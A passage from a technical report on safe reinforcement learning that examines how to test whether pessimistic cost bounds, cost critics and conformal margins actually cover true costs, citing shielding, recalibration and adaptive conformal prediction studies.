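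The number of runs needed depends on how much the cost varies. If the true cost is 2.0, with a standard deviation of 4 between runs, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.4. A bound of 2.3 is valid, but the measured average will exceed it 23% of the time, making the bound look wrong. With 1,600 runs, the standard error is 0.1, and this almost never happens.

The results should include coverage, the average and largest miss, and the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. They should also include the height of the bounds, because a bound of 100 always holds for the robot but is useless. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of neural predictions for a car's bumper beam, reports the average width of its uncertainty bands alongside coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) does the same for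 intervals with a 90% target in policy evaluation.

Repeating the comparison at several confidence levels also helps. Malik and colleagues plot the actual frequency against the stated probability at each level, which gives a straight diagonal line for a calibrated model. For an ensemble of cost critics, one could plot coverage at k = 0.5, 1 and 2 in the same way.

### A 95% bound with 20% coverage near the limit

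Suppose a bound with a stated confidence of 95% holds in 950 of the 1,000 states, so it looks perfectly calibrated overall. If 50 of the states are near the safety limit and 40 of the 50 misses are among them, coverage there is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The other 950 states have only 10 misses, so coverage there is 98.9%.

The bound matters most in those 50 states. On open floor, where the true cost is 0.1 and the limit is 2.5, a moderate error doesn't affect whether an action passes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that aggregate calibration doesn't guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical subgroups.

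A smaller random sample would probably hide the problem. Among 100 randomly chosen states, about 5 would be near the limit and about 5 would be misses, which is the number of misses expected from a good 95% bound. So the tester should deliberately collect more states near the limit and report their coverage separately.

A bound that is slightly too low can matter more than one that is far too low. With a limit of 2.5, a bound of 2.4 on a true cost of 2.6 is only 0.2 too low, but it lets the robot take an action that exceeds the limit. A bound of 10 on a true cost of 14 is 4 too low, but the robot still rejects the action. Counting the approved actions whose true cost exceeds the limit is therefore also useful.

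### Resets, rare failures and a changing policy

Repeated runs from one state require a way to return to it. A simulator can do this if it can save and restore everything that affects the future, including the speed of a moving obstacle that the robot can't see. A physical robot would have to get back to the same position at the same speed, perhaps centimetres from a pillar. If the bound is too low there, the runs that reveal the error will involve real collisions.

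Without resets, the tester gets only one run from each visited state. The tester can still compare the average bound with the average cost, much as Wu and colleagues did for CAL, but errors in different states can cancel out. If the bound is 1 too high in half the states and 1 too low in the rest, the averages match but coverage is only 50%. Runs from neighbouring states of one episode also share most of their steps, so they aren't independent. Singh therefore counts 10,000 recorded steps as only 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps.

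Checking bounds on rare failures takes many more runs. Suppose a safety critic gives an upper bound of 0.001 on the probability of a fall, and the true probability is 0.002. In 100 runs there is an 82% chance of seeing no falls. It takes about 8,000 runs for the expected fall rate to be two standard errors above the bound. Repeating this for 1,000 states, with episodes of 1,000 steps, takes 8 billion steps, 800 times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train an agent.

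The result also applies to only one policy. After the next update, the same action in the same state has a different expected cost, and the robot visits different states. A practical compromise is to freeze the policy at a few points in training and test the bounds at each one.

If a safety filter changes the robot's actions, any test of the upper bounds must run with the filter on. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents such a filter and a theorem that assumes the trajectories used for calibration are statistically interchangeable with those in deployment. The paper acknowledges that filtering can violate this assumption if the calibration data contain no recovery actions.

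### Small Bellman errors with large cost errors

Because repeated runs are expensive, it is tempting to check the critic against itself. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

Bellman error = Q(s, a) − E[c + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error can be computed from recorded steps alone, and it is zero everywhere if the critic is exactly right. But *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can be small even when the critic's values are badly wrong. The critics in that paper estimate reward, but the same algebra applies to cost.

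The first reason is that the critic's errors at successive steps can cancel. The Bellman error equals the critic's error at the current step minus γ times its expected error at the next step. With γ = 0.99, a critic that underestimates every cost by 2 has a Bellman error of only −2 + 1.98 = −0.02. If its errors were instead randomly +2 or −2, the Bellman error would typically be about 2 in size, a hundred times larger, even though the critic would be equally inaccurate. At this γ, when the average absolute Bellman error is 1, the critic's average absolute error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

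When data are missing, a critic can also underestimate costs while having zero Bellman error on the data. Suppose the data contain a cost-free step from a doorway into a corridor, but nothing beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that estimates a cost of 0.99 at the doorway and 1 in the corridor has zero Bellman error on that step, even if the true costs are 49.5 and 50.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared Bellman error with value error on simulated running and walking tasks, taking the true values from runs of the policy. They tested a method that directly minimises the Bellman error and the more usual method, which trains towards a delayed copy of the critic. With the noisiest data on a humanoid task, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63% of the average true value. The usual method had a Bellman error of 484 but a value error of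 10%.

The Bellman error still gives some information about the critic's error. The two were strongly correlated when the data came from the policy itself and the algorithm stayed the same. The sign of the Bellman error also matters, because the critic's error equals the average signed Bellman error over the policy's future steps, divided by 1 − γ. If the Bellman error is never negative anywhere the policy can go, the critic never underestimates the cost. But even a slightly negative average can use up the robot's budget, as the accumulated bias did in the previous section.

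### Latent Q-Barrier and its one-step check

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) reports a check of this kind for an ensemble of cost critics. The agent trains on many related tasks, and its network parameters then stay fixed. It adapts to a new task only by taking the record of its earlier episodes as input.

The upper bound is the highest of four critics' estimates of the cost still to come. Before each step, a shield compares each candidate action's bound with the remaining budget. In continuous tasks, the candidates are eight actions drawn from the policy. If the bound exceeds the budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e⁻ˣ, so an excess of 1 reduces the weight to 37% of its original value but doesn't rule the action out.

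The deployed version is less cautious than this because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. With 20 collisions left and a factor of 1.25, an action with an upper bound of 24 gets no penalty.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin between budget and bound can shrink from one step to the next by no more than the sum of two errors. The first is the amount by which the critic falls short of the Bellman upper bound. The second is a learned model's error in predicting the next state, multiplied by a limit on how steeply the critic's estimates change. Nothing in the method keeps these errors small, and Kwon and colleagues say the result doesn't certify safety for the running agent. They call the ensemble a "deployment-time heuristic" for making underestimates less likely.

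They measured both errors on 50 evaluation tasks per environment. A step passes the check if

highest estimate now ≥ cost of the step + 0.999 × lowest bound among the next candidate actions

where the next state is the model's prediction. The table also shows what happens when the mean of the four critics replaces their maximum. The shortfall is the average amount by which steps fail the check, with passes counted as zero.

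| Environment | Model's prediction error | Steps that pass, mean | Steps that pass, maximum | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden hazards | 0.003 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 0.008 | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Car robot | 0.009 | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| Two-legged runner | 0.046 | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged runner | 0.005 | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.09 | 0.72 |

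Taking the maximum helped in three environments and made both measures worse in two. It can make them worse because it raises both sides of the inequality. Suppose all four critics estimate 10 for the current action, and 8, 9, 10 and 11 for the next one. If the step has a cost of 0.3 and there is no discount, the mean satisfies the inequality because 0.3 + 9.5 is less than 10, but the maximum violates it because 0.3 + 11 is more than 10.

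The pass rates do not measure coverage, because a step can fail when the next estimate is too high and pass when both estimates are too low by similar amounts. The check also uses the lowest bound at the next step, while the shield often picks another action. Even a perfect pass rate would therefore not guarantee that the bound is above the deployed policy's true cost.

A small error in the predicted state doesn't guarantee a small error in cost. The grid environment had the smallest prediction error, but that error changed the estimated cost by 0.36 on average, more than in any other environment. The critics there are very sensitive to small changes in the state. (Comparisons between environments are rough, since each has its own scale for costs and states.)

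The diagnostics also can't isolate the effect of unfamiliar surroundings, because they have no matching figures for the training layouts. In the grid, point and car environments, goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. In the two running environments, only the target speed varies, and the test speeds come from the same range as the training speeds, although the paper's captions describe all five environments as out of distribution.

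The shield did improve behaviour. After a few episodes in a new task, the shielded policy's average cost was no higher than the unshielded policy's in any of the five environments, and its reward was higher in four. In the fifth, a two-legged running task, cost fell by 81% and reward by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the large prediction error there made the shield more cautious. Any such effect must be indirect, because the shield doesn't use the prediction model when it chooses actions.

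In the point and car tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than the unshielded one during the first episodes, when it had the least experience with the new layout. A pessimistic estimate should protect most at that stage.

### A walking-robot model with too little stated uncertainty

Singh measured coverage for an ensemble of five predictors of a robot's next state. The ensemble is part of a published method for training ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from recorded data. The method uses the predictors' disagreement as a penalty on reward. Singh tested the released model on 20 separate trajectories and counted how often each predicted variable was within one standard deviation of its true value. For a calibrated normal distribution, this happens 68% of the time.

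Coverage was 16% at a single step and 4.6% over the first 100 steps, the length of the method's simulated runs. Reaching 68% coverage would require multiplying the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368. No fixed multiplier k would give 68% coverage at all three lengths, and k = 2 would be far too small at any of them.

The disagreement still ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, and was a better guide to them than the number of steps ahead. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so the correlation can be this high even when coverage is almost zero.

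Hou and colleagues found almost no such relationship for their cost critics, possibly because critics, unlike state predictors, can share a mistake through their training targets.

Much of the shortfall comes from how the ensemble works. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, and the released code feeds their average prediction back to all five after every step, so their differences can't build up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained five fully separate networks, which reached 60% with this change, but that test had only four held-out trajectories. Three separate networks reached 48% on 20 trajectories.

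The results come from a single-author preprint that tested one robot with one gait on flat ground. The released model's training data are unknown and may include the test trajectories. Singh also didn't train a policy, so the effect on behaviour is untested. But coverage was poor even though the surroundings hardly changed, and an unfamiliar corridor would be a harder test.

In 2019, Malik and colleagues described the uncertainty estimates of deep networks as often inaccurate. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, cites earlier work in which deep ensembles had good coverage on new data in some examples, though it adds that they rarely match Gaussian processes.

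*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) identifies practical difficulties in representing epistemic uncertainty about value functions and passing it reliably from one state to another. On an artificial regression problem, the quality of the uncertainty estimates depended on the kind of random prior the networks used.

The test is harder to interpret for models that learn from camera images, because they usually predict a compressed, or latent, state, and a band around a latent variable doesn't translate directly into centimetres or collisions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds that the spread of an ensemble's latent predictions mixes randomness with lack of knowledge. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends tracking coverage and predicted cost as simulated runs get longer, which would bring the test closer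 to the cost that the budget limits.

### What a low violation count can show

Experiments on deep safe reinforcement learning offer several substitutes for a coverage test. The table lists the most relevant comparisons.

| Work | What it compared | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Average upper bound and average measured cost | Whether the bound is high enough on average |
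| Gao and colleagues | Critic's estimates and average cost over 1,000 episodes | Direction and size of the average error |
| Hou and colleagues | Disagreement and prediction error | Whether disagreement ranks errors |
| Bethell and colleagues | Uncertainty score and prediction error | Whether the score ranks errors |
| Kwon and colleagues | Estimates at neighbouring steps | One-step consistency |
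| Singh | Predicted and recorded robot states | Coverage for states, not costs |

None of the six comparisons reports the share of states in which the pessimistic cost estimate was at or above the true cost. Bethell and colleagues plot a "risk–coverage" curve, but coverage there means the share of predictions left after discarding the most uncertain ones, not how often the bound holds. Benchmarks give researchers little incentive to measure the bound, since Safety Gym ranks agents by reward and cost, not by the accuracy of their estimates.

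Experimenters rely mostly on violation counts. These are direct evidence of whether the robot stays safe, which is what people ultimately care about. If 100 independent episodes contain no violations, the policy's true violation rate in that environment is below about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Low violation counts are only weak evidence that the bound holds. If the bound is 1, the true cost is 2 and the limit is 2.5, the bound is half the true cost, but the robot is still within the limit. The bound may also be badly wrong next to pillars while a cautious starting policy keeps the robot on open floor. Or the Lagrange multiplier may respond to measured costs and compensate for the critic's error. In each case the count is low, but the error remains and can affect a later policy.

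A violation doesn't prove that the bound was wrong, either, because single episodes can exceed a budget that limits only the average.

An agent's cost may also be low in one set of episodes and high in another. In the car task with 20 hazards, Bethell and colleagues' agent stayed close to its cost limit of 5 during training but averaged a cost of 20.30 over ten deployment episodes. Ten episodes with such variable costs give only a rough estimate, but all eight methods in the comparison averaged more than 20 in deployment, including those that had stayed close to the limit during training.

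## What happens to safety when the assumptions fail

The safety proofs for bandits and for learned models of the environment follow the same four steps:

1. The unknown function is regular, for example because its RKHS norm is below a known limit.
2. So, with high probability, the upper bound on cost is valid for every state and action, at all times.
3. The agent takes only actions whose upper bound is within the budget.
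4. So the true cost is within the budget.

The last step is simple logic, so a failed assumption has to break one of the others.

If the norm limit is unknown, β is a guess and the bound may be invalid, even if the function is regular. In the SafeOpt experiments, setting the norm limit too low led to safety violations on some functions.

Features that change during training also make the bound invalid. A Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, so a measurement at one state always gives the same amount of information about another. A neural network learns features, the internal quantities from which its last layer computes the output, and these determine which states it treats as similar. Suppose the features are at first identical for open floor and for a thin pillar. After 99 visits to open floor, the standard formula for a linear last layer gives both an uncertainty of 0.1, on a scale where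 1 means no data. If later training separates the two, the uncertainty at the pillar returns to 1, and every action the agent approved there in the meantime relied on a margin ten times too small. Wendl and colleagues use neural networks because the networks can learn features that represent the dynamics accurately. This probably improves the predictions, but it leaves no fixed kernel for defining a norm limit.

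Without a safe starting policy, the third step fails because the robot must act even though no action has a cost bound within the budget. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that an agent without prior information will likely violate the constraints while it explores. SOOPER avoids this only by assuming a safe prior policy.

### Contact, yes-or-no costs and noise

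A robot that barely clears a pillar drives on, but if it steers a millimetre closer, it hits the pillar and stops. Its next position therefore changes discontinuously with its steering, and so does a cost that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A discontinuous function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. The first step of the proof then fails because no value of B is correct.

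Suppose the robot has no collision at a steering setting of 0.40 but starts to clip the pillar just before 0.45, which raises the cost from 0 to 1. With a length scale of 0.2 and one exact cost measurement of 0 at 0.40, a Gaussian process has a standard deviation of about 0.25 at 0.45, so β = 2 gives an upper bound of 0.49 there. A second collision-free trial at 0.35 lowers this bound to 0.17, so the additional safe data move it further from the true cost of 1.

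Random noise can remove the jump, because the budget limits the expected cost. Suppose the robot aims to clear the pillar by x metres, and its actual position varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Its expected cost is the probability of clipping the pillar, which falls smoothly from 50% at x = 0 to 2.3% at x = 0.2, with a maximum steepness of about 4 per metre. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* similarly points out that the probability of failure is a continuous function of the policy, although failure itself is binary.

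For a robot accurate to a millimetre, however, the steepest slope is about 400 per metre, which is finite but hardly more useful than a jump. The noise must also act before the contact. SOOPER's theory adds noise only after the dynamics function has determined the next state, so if that function jumps at the pillar, the Gaussian process still has to model the jump. A known yes-or-no cost weakens SOOPER's safety proof less, because the penalty depends on the largest possible cost of a step and not on how smooth the cost is.

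### Searching until a bound fails

Even if a bound fails rarely, the agent may find the failures. Suppose the robot considers 100 actions that all exceed the limit, and each independently has a 5% chance that its upper bound is wrongly within the limit. The check rejects all 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so at least one unsafe action passes 99.4% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would require a bound that fails for only about one unsafe action in 10,000. The robot may still choose a safe action if there is one, but a route close to a pillar is often faster and so earns more reward.

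The same kind of selection makes the lowest of several cost estimates too low on average, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated the resulting disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move further apart, to 0.54 at a spacing of 1 (corrected from 0.22 in Smith and Winkler, 2007) and 0.07 at a spacing of 3. Disappointment is larger when there are many options of nearly equal cost, as with a robot's neighbouring steering angles. With 100 equal options, it is 2.5.

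*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) connects the optimizer's curse with overfitting in machine learning. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, argues that different corrections are needed for finding the best option and for estimating how good the chosen option is. A cost limit requires the correction for estimation, because the agent compares the estimate with a fixed number.

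If a bound holds for every action at once, the search cannot find an action where it fails, but a bound that holds only on average does not give this protection. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* with an example in which a margin has exactly the intended coverage at random points, while the share of chosen points that break the constraint can be anything from 0 to 100%.

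Thind and colleagues also measured the effect in three engineering problems: a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. In each, a learned model predicted whether a design met a requirement, such as a minimum water pressure, and an optimiser looked for the cheapest design predicted to meet it. They added a safety margin set from the model's errors on held-out designs, which covered 89% to 94% of random designs but hardly changed how often the optimiser's chosen design failed the true requirement.

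| Problem | Unsafe choices without the margin | Unsafe choices with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin led to more violations than no margin.

The optimiser's choice itself accounts for much of the loss in coverage. The model could also be worse near the edge of what it accepts, where the designs that do best on the objective tend to be, so Thind and colleagues compared the chosen designs in two of the problems with random ones equally close to the edge. In almost every run, coverage was lower for the chosen designs, by 12 to 70 percentage points, and it fell as low as 17%. A wider margin, meant to cover 99% of random designs, was enough for one type of model but made its chosen designs 20% to 26% worse on the objective. The wider margin was not enough for a neural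 network.

These were single decisions without any later states, but an agent that picks actions using a learned cost makes the same kind of choice at every step. It may also exploit errors in that cost more effectively than drawing 100 actions at random, because each policy update follows the critic's slope towards lower estimated cost. If the policy has 1,000 parameters and the critic's error is a constant slope across them, the best of 100 random steps exploits about 8% as much of the error as a step of the same length straight down the slope. Training repeats these downhill steps many thousands of times. Gao and colleagues describe the result in constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent takes actions with high reward and high cost because they look safe.

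### When errors at different actions are correlated

The 99.4% figure depends on the errors being independent, but a network's errors at neighbouring steering angles are probably similar. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two actions, the chance that at least one of the 100 unsafe actions passes falls to 56%. It falls to 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and to 5% if the errors are identical.

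On average, 5 of the 100 unsafe actions pass, however correlated the errors are. When errors are correlated, failures are rarer, but more unsafe actions pass in each one. When at least one passes, the average is about 9 at a correlation of 0.5 and 27 at 0.9. If the errors are identical, all 100 pass, and drawing more actions can't help the robot.

Errors are also correlated over time. The critic gives the same wrong estimate at every visit until training changes it, so a robot that clips a pillar in one episode will probably clip it again in the next. Correlation between neighbouring actions doesn't protect the robot for long either. If the robot encounters 100 kinds of obstacle, and the critic has an independent 5% chance of rating all the unsafe actions as safe for each kind, the chance of at least one such failure is again 99.4%.

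### Collisions correct only the underestimates

Suppose the limit on discounted cost is 2.5 and there are two routes the robot hasn't tried. One has a true cost of 4 but an estimate of 1, so the robot takes it and has collisions, and the new data raise the estimate. The other has a true cost of 1 but an estimate of 4. The robot never takes that route, so it never collects the data that would lower the estimate.

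Feedback therefore corrects only underestimates of cost. After long training, most of the remaining errors should be overestimates, and a test might find that the critic's bound holds almost everywhere. But much of the correction will have come from collisions. A larger pessimism coefficient reduces collisions, but it also increases the number of good routes that the robot never tries.

The cost estimate for a route the robot avoids can still fall. Data from similar routes can lower it, which is how SafeOpt extends its safe set, and exploratory actions sometimes take the robot onto the route anyway. With a neural critic, though, nobody controls which estimates change when new data arrive.

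Correcting underestimates of cost leads to the most safety violations early in training, when the critic has seen little data. Agents with conservative critics still failed when the permitted probability of failure was set to zero. Agents can also incur these violations and still learn little. In a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 1, Mani and colleagues report a total cost of 2,715 and a success rate of 8.8% for constrained policy optimisation.

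A clear example of lasting caution comes from a small grid world in which an agent must cross an island without stepping into water. Water ends the episode with a penalty, and only the goal gives a reward. A standard deep Q-learning agent soon assigned low values to every state, safe or not. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended, and did not consistently reach the goal. This agent had no separate cost critic and no deliberate pessimism, so a few early penalties can be enough to make an agent overcautious.

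Mani and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience. However, a second agent, given its distance to the nearest water as an additional input, explored more widely and learned to reach the goal. Early failures alone don't explain the difference, because the second agent faced the same penalties. The first agent couldn't tell which states its failures applied to, so it generalised them to the whole island.

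Whether an error makes the robot stall or violate its constraints also depends on where the error enters. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to steer around a forbidden disk to a goal. With exact distances to the disk, it reached the goal safely. It stalled and never arrived when random noise was added to the distances, or when a network learned them from only half of the workspace. With exact distances but a wrong speed in the planner's internal model, it reached the goal but violated the constraints in three of five runs.

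Noise made the planner too cautious, whereas noisy estimates led to unsafe choices in the 100-action example, probably because a path has to pass a check at every step. If each of 30 steps on a safe path has an independent 5% chance of looking unsafe, the path passes every check only 21% of the time. Noise tends to cause violations when only one of many alternatives has to pass, and over-caution when every part of a single plan has to. A robot that chooses among many long routes faces both effects, and it is hard to predict which will be stronger.

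### Void, unsafe and useless are three different claims

If an assumption fails, the proof no longer supports any conclusion about the robot, but the robot may still avoid collisions.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* illustrates the difference. Its theorem assumes a Lipschitz continuous safety signal and all-time calibration. In its pendulum experiment, the cost is 1 when the pendulum drops below a height of 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the model is an ensemble of neural networks. The theorem doesn't apply, yet the agent kept its cost within the limit, while a version without the constraint stayed above it. (Even with valid assumptions, the theorem would allow some violations, and its limit on them grows exponentially with the length of an episode.)

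Showing that a method is unsafe requires measuring violations or explaining why they are likely in a particular setting. The selection effect explains why violations are likely where many unsafe actions offer high reward and the critic's errors vary, and why they are much less likely in open areas away from hazards.

A method's usefulness depends on the alternatives. A critic that lets the robot exceed its budget in one episode out of 20 is unsafe by most standards, but it is useful if every other method does so in one out of five. Even a valid bound is useless if it never lets the robot move.

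A method can be safe even when its guarantee is void, so critics of heuristic pessimism are wrong when they infer, as they sometimes do, that it is unsafe because the guarantee fails. Defenders sometimes make the opposite mistake and conclude from a low violation count that the guarantee still roughly holds. In the pendulum experiment, the low cost isn't evidence for pessimism, because the algorithm chooses the agent's policy using an optimistic estimate of the constraint.

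### Where the defence of heuristic pessimism holds

There is a good case for pessimism without calibration. Cost critics tend to underestimate costs, so raising their estimates moves them in the right direction on average. Conservative critics reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods, and removing CAL's margin increased violations significantly. Margins with proven guarantees are often so large that the robot can't do its task, so engineers are left to choose between a heuristic margin and none.

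Heuristic margins don't always help, as the 6 runs out of 15 show, but an engineer can test whether they do when failures are repeatable and tolerable. Suppose the robot moves at walking speed among padded pillars. The engineer can count collisions with and without the margin, raise k if there are too many, and lower it if the robot stops doing its job. If pessimism cuts the failure rate from 1% of episodes to 0.5%, the engineer can expect 5 collisions in 1,000 episodes instead of 10. Whether the bound is valid hardly matters here, because the engineer cares about collisions and can count them directly.

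Suppose a single collision destroys the robot or injures someone. Halving the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 episodes only from 99.996% to 99.3%. To bring that chance down to 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 0.001%. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. Those episodes have to run where a failure is tolerable, usually in a simulator, and the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches the real robot.

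The usual ways to compensate for a bad bound (a Lagrange multiplier based on measured costs, new data, and tuning k) don't help here, because they all rely on observed failures and the goal is to prevent the first one.

If an engineer has to run such a robot, a pessimistic critic is still a better choice than an ordinary one because it probably lowers the risk. But whether to run the robot at all depends on how large the remaining risk is, and the engineer can't estimate that from a margin whose coverage is unknown.

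## Recalibration, conformal bounds, tests on fresh episodes and fallback policies

Engineers who don't know a margin's coverage can measure prediction errors on data the networks didn't train on and use them to correct the margin. They can also test the finished policy directly, or keep the agent in states where they trust its model. These methods generally guarantee less than the all-time calibration condition would, but most work without a norm limit.

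### Recalibrating a model's probabilities

Malik and colleagues add recalibration to ordinary model-based learning. After each round of data collection, they set aside some of the recorded steps as a calibration set and train the model on the rest. For each calibration step, they compute the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. With a calibrated model, 90% of these probabilities are at or below 0.9. If only 70% are, a small function R, fitted to the calibration set, maps the model's 0.9 to the observed 0.7.

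Suppose the robot's model predicts the next position with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so its 90% upper bound is 1.28 cm above the mean. On the calibration set, 90% of outcomes fall below the model's 99% bound, which is 2.33 cm above the mean. The recalibrated 90% bound is therefore 2.33 cm above the mean. In effect, recalibration estimates the coefficient k for one-step predictions from data instead of guessing it.

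The 2019 experiments measured reward, not safety. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the recalibrated agent needed half as many samples as the previous leading method. In a stock-keeping task based on sales at an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, recalibration cut the share of missing items from 5.4% to 2.8% but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. The paper reports an overall improvement of 14%, but the totals in its table imply 18%.

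A test on bandit problems is closer to this report's subject, because the algorithm chose actions by an upper confidence bound that assumes rewards are linear. On two artificial data sets with linear rewards, recalibration made no real difference. On four real data sets it helped, in one case raising the total reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. So recalibration can partly make up for a wrong assumption about the reward function.

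However, R depends only on the stated probability, so it adjusts every margin by the same rule, whatever the state. Suppose the model's stated standard deviation is right on open floor but five times too small next to pillars, where the robot spends 10% of its time. A multiplier of 2.1 then gives 95% coverage overall, but 98% on open floor and 66% next to pillars. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the right value for a policy, but that value is also an average over the states the policy visits in the long run. A new policy visits different states, and the old R may be wrong for them.

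Recalibrating one-step predictions also doesn't correct longer simulations, since the multiplier that Singh's walking-robot model needed grew with the number of steps. Even one-step predictions are difficult to recalibrate when the state has many components, because the method recalibrates each one separately. If ten components have 95% bounds that fail independently, all ten bounds hold at once only about 60% of the time.

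### Adding a quantile of past errors

Conformal prediction can compute an upper bound on cost from a critic that doesn't output probabilities. Suppose a critic predicts the number of collisions in an episode, and the engineer has recorded 99 episodes that the critic didn't train on. For each episode, the engineer subtracts the predicted cost from the actual cost, then sorts the 99 differences, called residuals, from smallest to largest. For a 90% bound, the engineer adds the 90th residual to each new prediction. If that residual is 6 and the critic predicts 17 collisions for a new episode, the upper bound is 23. In general, with n recorded episodes and a permitted probability α that the actual cost exceeds the bound, the engineer adds the residual at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

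The proof requires the old and new episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new residual then has the same chance of taking any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. The argument holds for any finite number of episodes and any network, although a bad network gets a large margin. A 95% bound requires at least 19 episodes, and a 99.9% bound requires at least 999.

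Even when exchangeability holds, this guarantee holds only on average over episodes, so the failures can all happen in the same difficult floor layout. It also covers the cost of one episode, whereas the budget limits the expected cost. If the bound is 23 in every episode and fails in 10% of them, the robot could have up to 1,000 collisions in each failed episode, and the mean cost could be as high as 121.

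The residual can also be the largest prediction error in an episode. The margin then holds throughout a new episode with probability 1 − α, which is a much stronger guarantee than a separate 90% bound at each step. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for a car avoiding a pedestrian. The car plans a route that is safe for every pedestrian path within a radius q of the predicted one.

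They also explain why learning breaks the guarantee. Suppose the calibration data come from a slow car and give a small margin. The car can now drive faster and closer to the pedestrian, but the pedestrian reacts to this, and the old residuals no longer describe the new behaviour. Collecting new residuals changes the margin, which changes the plan, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour again. The robot among pillars has a milder version of this problem because the pillars don't react, but a new policy still takes the robot to places where the critic's errors may be larger.

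One response is to weight the old episodes by how much more likely the new policy is to produce them. Each weight is a product of ratios, one for each step. If the new policy is 1.05 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, an episode of 100 steps gets a weight of 131, and one of 1,000 steps gets a weight above 10²¹. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* avoids these long products by using only a few recorded steps and drawing the remaining return from a quantile critic. The critic's errors then enter the calibration data, so the paper's coverage guarantee includes terms for them as well as for errors in the weights.

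### Changing the margin after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction gives up exchangeability and corrects the margin as the agent goes along. After each step k it updates the failure probability from which it computes the next margin:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + δ·(α − eₖ)

where α is the intended share of misses, δ is a step size, and eₖ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances 19 successes.

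Adding up the updates shows that at most 20 of 300 bounds can fail, whatever the environment does, if αₖ starts at 0.05 and the margin becomes infinite whenever αₖ drops to zero or below. But all 20 failures may happen next to pillars, and the margin grows only after a miss. An infinite margin also rules out every action, so the robot then needs a fallback policy.

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, apply the rule to a safety function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. In their robot task, an action passes if

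predicted h at the next state ≥ 0.5·(current h) + margin

So if h is now 0.4 and the margin is 0.05, the prediction must be at least 0.25. The paper claims that the condition then holds with probability at least 1 − α at every step. The proof takes this probability from standard conformal prediction, which requires exchangeability, but the adaptive rule controls only the average over time.

The experiments used a simulated robot moving in a plane and an inverted pendulum, with ten learning runs of 50 episodes each. The agents stayed in the safe region throughout training, while versions without the conformal margin left it. With the model that needed less computation, the robot's closest approach to an obstacle of radius 0.6 was about 0.007 on average. This safety record is far better than a 5% miss rate would suggest, probably because the rule lets h fall by at most half at each step, which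 leaves a reserve when a bound is missed. All the models were Gaussian processes or linear models with fixed features, so the experiments don't show how well the rule works with a neural network whose features change during training.

### Enlarging the margin before each policy change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee in every episode, including those right after a policy update. They first run the current plan several times and compute the conformal radius. Before changing the plan, they add the greatest effect that the change could have on the pedestrian:

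change in the pedestrian's path ≤ β_T × largest change in the car's controls

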